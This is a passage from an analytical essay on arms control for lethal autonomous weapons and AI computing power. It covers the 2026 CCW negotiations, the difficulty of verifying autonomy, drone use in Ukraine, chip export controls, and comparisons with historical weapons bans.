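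Critics answer that soldiers are lawful targets, so the second prohibition would forbid attacks that are legal today. It would also have the odd result that a drone could destroy a lorry with twelve soldiers inside but could not attack one soldier walking beside it. The landmine treaty draws a similar line by allowing mines that vehicles set off, and it gained many members that way.

The phrase "designed or used" is broader than the laser protocol, which covers only design. Under the protocol, an army can determine whether a weapon complies when it buys it. But the same camera-equipped drone can attack a tank or a person, so a rule about design alone would miss much of the problem. A rule about use would cover those cases, but it depends on soldiers' judgement in combat, which is where the submarine rules failed.

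### The American and Russian positions

Neither the United States nor Russia argues that machines should fight without human control. They object to binding rules on what human control requires.

According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for adding preemptive restrictions. He said human control is important but each state should choose its form. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does to civilians.

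The American delegate went into more detail. She praised the expert group for agreeing on what makes these weapons distinctive and on how human judgement helps an army obey the law. The United States wanted several more years of work, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

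A serious argument supports this reluctance. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A new treaty would either repeat that or forbid some lawful attacks, possibly including ones that a machine would carry out more accurately than a frightened soldier. Negotiators who define the technology now may also define it badly. Austria replied at the same meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself. It becomes very hard to accuse any state of abandoning human control if each may decide what counts as human control.

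China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the Geneva talks, and in 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. But its definition included weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, and few armies would want such weapons. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising a new technology.

### The agreement of September 2026

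The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the laser protocol and the weak landmine rules. Its 128 parties still decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the mandate reprinted by the United Nations (2025). The group could therefore write the contents of a treaty without agreeing to have one.

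Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), drafted a text and revised it over three years, with 30 days of formal meetings. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text also calls for enough human judgement and control to ensure that an attack complies with the law of war. It covers responsibility for what the weapons do and measures to reduce risk, which depend on the user's ability to understand a weapon's likely effects.

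Delegations gave up a lot to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to exercise human control. France still saw both tiers in the text, with some systems prohibited and others regulated, but it also listed gaps, such as how to review a weapon again after it has been modified.

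### The vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution asking the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. In 2023 the United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

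The 163 votes were cast in a committee, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts some weeks later. The resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the votes can't all be counted as support for a treaty.

States had two plans for binding rules to consider before the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their plan specified no prohibitions and would have built on the September text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

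On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had predicted a dispute over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's plan at first. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the delegates then spent two days and most of a night weakening it.

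| | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| **Before the conference** | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| **Thursday evening** | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies existing law |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
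| **Saturday, 3:30** | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is gone |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of this happened in private, but other accounts agree on the outcome. The legal news site Jurist reports that the expert group has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and either superpower can still veto a binding protocol at that stage.

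Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. In a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026). The ICRC, which had warned during the conference that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control, said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The new wording goes slightly further than that of 2023, because the group must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but it goes no further on the instrument's legal force.

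The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" one. A state that is only open to a treaty may not make sacrifices to get it. Still, the count is probably a better measure of support for binding rules than the Assembly vote.

A majority of states could write a treaty outside the convention, as Canada and its allies did with landmines, and Løvold thinks they should. South Africa and South Korea, which both want progress, warned against splitting the talks. India and Russia objected too. A treaty outside the convention could contain real prohibitions, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly not join, and they are among the states whose autonomous weapons matter most.

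### The same drone in two modes

Any agreement would be hard to check. For example, a pilot can attack a vehicle with a small drone that has a guidance computer. The pilot flies the drone by video link and marks the vehicle on the screen. Software then follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, so the drone still arrives if a jammer cuts the link over the last few hundred metres. Most definitions would not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target.

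Now suppose a programmer lets the software choose as its target whichever object in the picture most resembles a tank. The drone has the same camera, computer and explosive, and a video of the strike would look much the same. An investigator who recovered the wreck might find software capable of choosing targets, but this would not prove that anyone had switched it on. An army could also remove the feature before an inspection and reinstall it later that day.

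Inspecting the software would involve a sharp trade-off between detecting violations and disclosing military secrets, because code that shows how a drone recognises a tank also shows an enemy how to disguise one.

Even when a person must approve every attack, they may have too little time to check the target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system called Lavender had marked for bombing in Gaza. Israel's army disputed the account and said that its analysts examine targets independently. Lavender listed targets but did not fire weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Operators who supervise many drones would face the same time pressure. If one operator supervises ten drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, the operator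 has 30 seconds for each decision, or six seconds with 50 drones.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in 2013. For each attack, an army would keep a secret record of what the operator saw and did, and store a short digital fingerprint of that record where nobody could alter it. If another state later challenged the attack, the army could release the record, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint to see whether it had been changed. This would not reveal attacks that an army never recorded, or show whether the operator was paying attention. It would also work only if the accused state agreed to open its files. Even so, armies might find the records useful for their own discipline.

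### What drones in Ukraine show about military value

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming has given both sides a strong reason to depend less on radio links. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that software that guides a drone on its final approach raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her figures are rough, but at their midpoints an army needs between six and seven drones for each hit without the software and about 1.3 with it. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance computer adds $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. A side that gave up the software would need about five times as many drones to score the same number of hits, and pilots to fly them.

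In most of these attacks a person still picks the target. When Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in June 2025 and struck bombers on several air bases, its security service said that pilots flew them remotely and that software could take over if the signal failed. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used drone swarms running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times. Soldiers choose the target area, and the drones, typically three, coordinate when each will strike.

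Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said can search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and a captured drone is better evidence of what its makers intended than of how soldiers used it.

It is unclear from 2026 reports how common such attacks are. According to the Associated Press, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but not on a wide scale. Deen writes that autonomous weapons are increasingly being deployed in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African wars, but most armed drones in those wars have a remote pilot. The documented value of autonomy is mainly in guiding a weapon after a person has chosen the target. That would leave some room for a rule on choosing targets,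 except that a software change can turn a weapon that guides itself to a target into one that also chooses it.

Armies have one good substitute for autonomy. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which jammers cannot block and which keeps a person in control until the end of the flight. The fibre snags, adds weight and limits the range to a few tens of kilometres at best. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so the fibre does not help an army that is short of people.

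### A campaign built on older models

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer explain why they doubt that the landmine campaign's strategy suits autonomous weapons. They compare the campaign against these weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines, some of whose people also joined it. The earlier campaigns asked governments to ban a recognisable weapon. Campaigners could show photographs of it and of the people it had injured, and an army could give it up without losing much else.

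Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so there is no single object to stigmatise. Images of humanoid robots took its place, and Rosert and Sauer think these misled the public by making the problem look like science fiction. Few victims could be identified, because autonomous weapons cause the same injuries as other weapons. Autonomous weapons were also likely to have much more military value than lasers or mines. Crootof had reached a similar conclusion about the laser precedent in 2015.

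They also questioned the argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. That argument worked against landmines because a mine can never distinguish a soldier from a child, but better software might one day allow autonomous weapons to do so. In earlier work they advised campaigners to rely more on human dignity, an objection that applies even if the weapons are accurate. They favoured a positive duty to maintain human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

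Much of this has held up. The campaign now supports two tiers, and the agreed text of September 2026 is organised around human judgement and control. But the change has not won over the states that matter most. A duty of human control fits the technology better than a ban does, but it is vaguer and harder to verify. That makes it harder to use stigma, which worked against mines but depends on clear violations. Perhaps no strategy would have succeeded against a weapon this useful.

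### Controls on drone parts

If the use of a weapon is hard to see, governments might control its inputs. The United States, the European Union and their partners have tried this on a large scale during the war in Ukraine, working since 2022 to keep electronics out of Russian weapons factories. Their common list of high-priority goods has 50 categories, with the most important chips at the top.

Sanctions have not stopped the supply of parts. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines captured weapons, traced components of Iranian drones used in Ukraine to more than 70 manufacturers, and 82 percent of the components came from American companies. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level. Most of these goods passed through traders in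 China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere. By Ukraine's count, Russia launched about 11,000 long-range drones and decoys in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025.

Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for others. Russia's output might have grown even faster without the controls, but higher prices for cheap parts will not stop a government determined to fight.

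The chips that make a drone autonomous are especially hard to withhold. Ukrainian intelligence found that the V2U drone used a Chinese-assembled minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, made for robots and cameras. A developer's kit with one of the smaller Orin modules costs about $250 and has roughly a sixtieth of the top speed of the H100 data-centre chip. Hobbyists and factories all over the world buy these modules.

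Limits on training compute would not help either. Suppose a program that recognises vehicles needs 10¹¹ operations to process one picture, and that training costs three times as much per picture as running the program. If the developer trains it on 100,000 pictures, going through the set 300 times, the total is

3 × 10¹¹ × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ operations

One H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do this in about six hours. The strictest ceiling in the draft superintelligence treaty, 10²⁴ operations, is about 100,000 times the computation required.

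Controls work better where one country dominates supply, as China does for many batteries, motors and cameras. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for other suppliers. China's export controls of November 2026 could matter more than the Western ones. But they serve Chinese policy, which may change, and they push buyers to build their own supply. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025 and was making more of the parts at home.

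None of these measures controls autonomy itself, because a drone that a person steers all the way to the target uses the same motors and batteries, and often the same computer, as one that picks its own target. Export controls can make drones scarcer for a particular enemy, but they don't give armies a reason to keep a human in charge.

### Human control of nuclear launch

States have agreed more easily on the narrower question of whether AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

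The line is clear, and states that accept it give up almost nothing. Leaders who have nuclear weapons do not want to hand over the most important decision they could make. A false alarm in an automated system could also destroy the country that built it, so each side benefits from its own restraint whatever the other does. Verification therefore matters less, and neither government offered any. The statement is a political commitment and does not cover AI that might analyse radar warnings or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide, so a person could formally keep control and still depend on a machine for everything they know.

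Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a commitment that would go far beyond nuclear launch. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

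An unwritten understanding can restrain states, as one did for years with anti-satellite weapons, but each government can describe this one as it likes. "Involved" might mean approving each strike or only launching the drone. In Geneva the same month, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict use through their terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied the Pentagon but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that they might one day be necessary for defence.

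The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It said it had no wish to do either of the things Anthropic feared, but that elected governments and the law, rather than a contractor, should set the limits on military operations. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force.

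The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company asked on 13 October for a new hearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

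A supplier has an advantage over a treaty inspector because it may be able to see how a customer uses its model or build refusals into it. The appeals court treated that advantage as a reason for distrust. A supplier's limits also depend on its rivals imposing the same ones, as members of the missile regime found when China and Turkey sold the drones that the United States withheld. These limits apply to large models that a company controls, but the program that steers a drone into a tank is small enough for an army to write itself.

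## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six historical cases differ in much more than the kind of rule governments chose. In the table below, the entries for military value and for the time a state would need to resume are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear material | Chemical and biological weapons | Missile technology | Submarine attacks on trade | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
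|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object controlled** | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Use, possession and exports; for chemicals, also industry | Exports of rockets, large drones and parts | Use against merchant ships | Use and transfer | The whole weapon |
| **Military value** | Very high | Moderate for gas, low for germs | High | High against islands | Low to moderate | Moderate, higher on a threatened land border |
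| **Civilian use** | Power and research, at few sites | Very wide | Space launch; wide for small drones and electronics | None | Wide for lasers, none for blinding | None |
| **Substitutes** | None | Explosives; chlorine for listed agents | Aircraft, cruise missiles, small drones | Surface ships, aircraft, sea mines | Dazzlers, ordinary weapons | Anti-vehicle mines, remotely fired charges |
| **States needed** | Main suppliers and any state that might want a bomb | Nearly all | All capable suppliers | Main naval powers | The few makers | Any state with a hostile neighbour |
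| **How others see cheating** | Inspection, intelligence | Inspection (chemicals only), defectors, victims | Intelligence, flight tests | Sinkings, with room to dispute the reason | Eye injuries, which do not reveal a laser's design | Casualties and clearance, which seldom identify who laid the mine |
| **Time needed to resume** | Months with enriched uranium in stock, years without | Days for chlorine, longer for nerve agents | None for a seller, years for a buyer | Hours | None for an army that has strong lasers | Up to about two years for new production |
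| **Outcome** | Slower spread, nine owners | Large arsenals destroyed; some states still used gas, and the Soviet Union hid a germ programme | Large missiles delayed, small drones hardly affected | Collapsed by the end of 1941 | No confirmed violation | Most members complied, five left |

Governments control nuclear bombs and long-range missiles, the most valuable weapons in the table, mainly by restricting the inputs needed to make them. In both cases the states that owned the weapons kept them and restricted everyone else's access. A use prohibition binds the owners too, so they have rarely accepted one for a weapon they rely on. These two cases therefore do not show that input controls suit valuable weapons better.

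Ease of detection does not explain the outcomes by itself. Everyone could see that submarines were sinking merchant ships, yet the rule restricting such attacks collapsed fastest. The laser ban depends on what a laser's designers intended, which an outsider can hardly tell, yet nobody has shown that any state broke it.

The cases also differ in how quickly a state can abandon restraint. The American navy needed only an order to abandon the submarine rules. Rearming with mines can take longer, despite Poland's talk of mining its border within 48 hours. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy one million mines, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028, about two years after Finland left the mine-ban treaty. A government at war would presumably move faster, but a state with no enriched uranium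 or plutonium needs years to build a bomb however much it hurries, and its neighbours can use those years to bargain, threaten or arm themselves.

### Counting 37 attempts since 1868

Six prominent cases may be unrepresentative. In an appendix to their study, Scharre and Lamberth list 37 attempts at arms control from 1868 onwards and code each by type of rule and result, as of 2022. The table groups their descriptions of the results into three columns.

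| Type of rule | Attempts | Successful | Partly or temporarily successful | Failed, collapsed or short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use prohibition** | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Use regulation** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weapon-type ban** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Non-proliferation regime** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Ban on placing weapons in a particular environment** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Others, such as limits on numbers and unwritten restraint** | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

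Prohibitions seem to do much better than regulations, since 8 of the 11 had at least partial success, against one of the three regulations. But the numbers are tiny. Suppose the type of rule made no difference, and the nine successes and five failures fell at random among these 14 attempts. The probability that the three regulations would get at most one success is then

[C(5,3) + 9 × C(5,2)] / C(14,3) = 100 / 364 ≈ 27 percent

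where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single judgement changes this figure a great deal. The one partly successful regulation is the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which Scharre and Lamberth code as a "mixed success". If it counts as a failure, the probability drops to about 5 percent.

They also code the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban on use, although it only limited which targets an army could bomb. Counting it as a regulation lowers the 27 percent to about 9 percent. The change is reasonable, but anyone who makes it already knows that the rule failed. The same reasoning could remove the 1899 gas declaration, another failure, from the prohibitions because it covered only projectiles.

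Scharre and Lamberth code some entries generously. They count the Hague rule against poison as successful, though Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres arguably broke it. They judge the 1925 Geneva Protocol by the battlefields of the Second World War, which leaves out the use of gas in Ethiopia before the war and against Iran after it. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful even though the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades. The entries also overlap, since five of them deal at least partly with poison or gas.

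A bigger problem is that governments tend to ban weapons they can do without. The four bans on placing weapons in a particular environment (Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed) all succeeded, but states had few or no such weapons there to remove. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successes concern weapons that were not very effective. Their appendix records the motive for each rule but not the weapon's military value, so it cannot show whether absolute rules lasted because they were absolute or because the weapons were of little use.

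Comparing two rules on the same weapon avoids part of this problem. The 1980 landmine regulations failed, but the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was much more successful. The partial gas ban of 1899 also failed, while the broader ban of 1925 mostly held on the battlefields of the Second World War. Both comparisons favour the absolute rule, but other conditions had changed too. The Cold War had ended before the landmine ban, and by 1939 the main armies were ready to retaliate with gas.

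The codes also date from 2022. Since then, five states have left the landmine treaty and Lithuania has left the ban on cluster munitions. New START, part of an entry coded as successful, expired in February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the highest annual casualty total since 2020 partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The code "Generally successful, with some exceptions" may still be fair for the landmine ban, but the exceptions now include states that once complied.

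### What input controls need

Input controls have worked best where the input was scarce and hard to replace, where states could tolerate inspection, and where those that abstained got something in return. For each of these conditions, there is at least one case that fits it badly.

Input controls work only if the input is scarce relative to the amount a weapon needs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroyed large arsenals, and inspectors verified the destruction of finished weapons at known depots. The Convention's controls on ingredients are weaker. Many of the chemicals it covers are common, and the controls work at all only because a military arsenal needs precursors by the tonne. A pathogen does not meet the scarcity condition however rare it is, because it multiplies.

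Of the cases, missile export controls fit the condition about inspection least well. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no inspectors, but it probably helped to end the Condor II missile program. Its members didn't need inspectors because each only had to police its own exports. They had no way to check what a buyer made at home or bought from North Korea. Inspection becomes necessary when a rule covers what states produce on their own territory.

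Iraq disarmed after 1991 without much of a bargain. It gave up its weapons of mass destruction under sanctions and military threats, with little in return, but it took a lost war to impose that coercion. North Korea shows that a bargain can also fail, because it accepted one and cheated. A bargain probably matters most for governments that are undecided about a weapon, as South Korea's was in the 1970s.

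### What use prohibitions need

A prohibition on use seems to work only when the weapon offers little unique value, the line between what is allowed and what is not is clear, and either the enemy can retaliate or others can see violations.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim about value. No other weapon can do what they do, yet no state has used one in war since August 1945, and the states that hold them have never agreed to a ban on use. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint between nuclear powers. It is a weaker explanation for the American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where the enemy had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes that decision largely to a taboo, while sceptics point to the lack of good targets and the risk of drawing in China or the Soviet Union. On either account, a state can leave a very valuable weapon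 unused if the retaliation and disgrace it expects outweigh the weapon's value.

The landmine treaty is a poor example of a bright line, because members still disagree about which anti-vehicle mines its definition covers. But lawyers and procurement officials deal with that question in peacetime, and a soldier whose army has destroyed its anti-personnel mines doesn't have to interpret the definition. The line has to be clear to whoever must obey it in a war, and under the submarine rules it never was.

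Blinding lasers fit the last condition worst. Violations are hard to prove, and few armies have blinding weapons to retaliate with. The ban has still held, most likely because the weapons have little military value. The threat of retaliation and the visibility of violations matter more when an army badly wants the weapon.

Even when violations are visible, someone has to be able and willing to respond, as Iraq's gas attacks on Iran showed. Sometimes soldiers themselves have responded. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one.

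### The order in which governments combined the rules

For poison gas, the ban on use came first, in 1925. Export controls followed sixty years later, and the 1993 treaty added industry inspections. Countries without a chemical industry had rejected export controls in 1925, whereas a ban on use applied to everyone.

This order probably made the later rules easier to accept. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control often builds on earlier agreements, and suggest that the landmine ban made the cluster munitions ban possible. But governments tightened precursor exports because Iraq had gassed Iranians. The Geneva Protocol mattered because it had already made that a violation, but it did not lead to the export controls by itself. The controls still looked unequal because the United States restricted other countries' purchases while keeping a large chemical weapons stockpile of its own. The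 1993 treaty removed that inconsistency by requiring the United States to destroy its stockpile.

Nuclear arms control differed in that the Non-Proliferation Treaty put the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons under inspection, while the states with the weapons never agreed to prohibit their use. China has promised not to use them first, but the United States and Russia make no such promise. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons entirely, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The superpowers could impose input controls before any ban on use because they had reactors, fuel and alliances to offer. The resulting inequality is still one of the main complaints against the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

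Combining input controls with use prohibitions helps because each covers some of the other's gaps. The chemical weapons ban makes chlorine attacks illegal although no schedule lists chlorine, and its inspections cover stockpiles, which the Geneva Protocol did not restrict. Missile technology is subject only to export controls, so a state that obtains a missile despite them faces no special rule on its use beyond the general laws of war.

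### Scores for computing power and autonomous weapons

The next table applies the same conditions to the two AI cases. For computing power, a use prohibition would forbid certain training runs or certain uses of a finished model, regardless of who owned the chips.

| | Scarce input | Tolerable inspection | Bargain for those who abstain | Low unique value | Bright line | Retaliation or visible violations |
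|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | Partly, and declining | Partly | Not yet | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No | No | No | Mostly no | Partly | Mostly no |

Advanced chips are scarce, but a given ability requires fewer of them each year, so the first score is only partial. Consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors may also serve as substitutes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these out of their analysis and say that further research is needed to establish whether they could be used to break an agreement.

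Al Ramiah and colleagues would probably score compute higher, since they regard the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for governing it. Ansari reports a similar view, that controlling chemical precursors is a strong analogy for controlling chips. But as training becomes more efficient, the chips needed for today's AI abilities become less like precursors and more like chlorine, which is too common to control.

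Opinions differ even more about inspection. Ansari quotes a researcher who thinks that, with preparation, the problems would shrink to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic, because traditional verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. But the two views concern different tasks. A limit on the size of training runs requires inspectors to measure computation, which they can partly do already, whereas a limit on dangerous abilities would require them to judge the model itself.

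No government has yet offered a bargain that would make abstaining worthwhile. Hatz describes one proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. Its members would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, doubt a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

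The bargain would also have to cover commercial losses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, argues that economic competition would drive AI development even if states overcame their military rivalry. Its table, likewise one author's qualitative assessment, rates verification as difficult for AI but notes that outsiders can partly observe large-scale computing.

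Advanced AI clearly does not meet the criterion of low unique value. A limit on training compute is precise but arbitrary, so it only partly counts as a bright line.

Retaliation gets a better score, because the United States and China could each resume training if the other cheated, though it is uncertain whether they could do so in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so that the number of chips doubles every six months, while research capacity doubles every year. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it cheated two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

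The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, this monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth from month 19, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

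These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might reveal, so the real limit could come sooner. A pause that also stopped the production of new chips should last longer, since growth in the number of chips shortens the response time. Even so, the time to respond in the model is a matter of months, whereas export controls and inspections often delayed a nuclear bomb by a decade.

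Autonomous weapons meet every condition for input control less well. Their parts are cheap and common, and no country has offered rivals anything substantial in return for forgoing the weapons. Because an army could change the software after an inspection, Scharre and Lamberth suggest devices that continuously monitor for changes, or code fixed permanently in the hardware. But a harmless update just before a conflict could then look like a violation and make the crisis worse.

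The conditions for a use prohibition leave more room for disagreement. Someone who favours a treaty could rate the unique value of autonomous weapons lower, since the documented advantage comes mainly from guidance after a person has chosen the target, but an army short of pilots would disagree. Campaigners see a fairly bright line in a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate agreed in November for delaying that prohibition. Governments that prefer voluntary norms would answer that the same drone can attack a tank or a person.

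Observers can seldom tell from a strike who or what chose the target, so the score for visible violations is low. It would be higher for rules about behaviour that others can observe. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules on how uncrewed warships act near other vessels. A foreign crew could see whether a ship kept its distance without knowing anything about its software.

They also suggest restricting features that outsiders can observe and that are hard to change. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, with or without autonomy. The Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be clearer, and violations would be easier to see. But it would also prohibit the drones that people steer, which both sides in Ukraine use in huge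 numbers.
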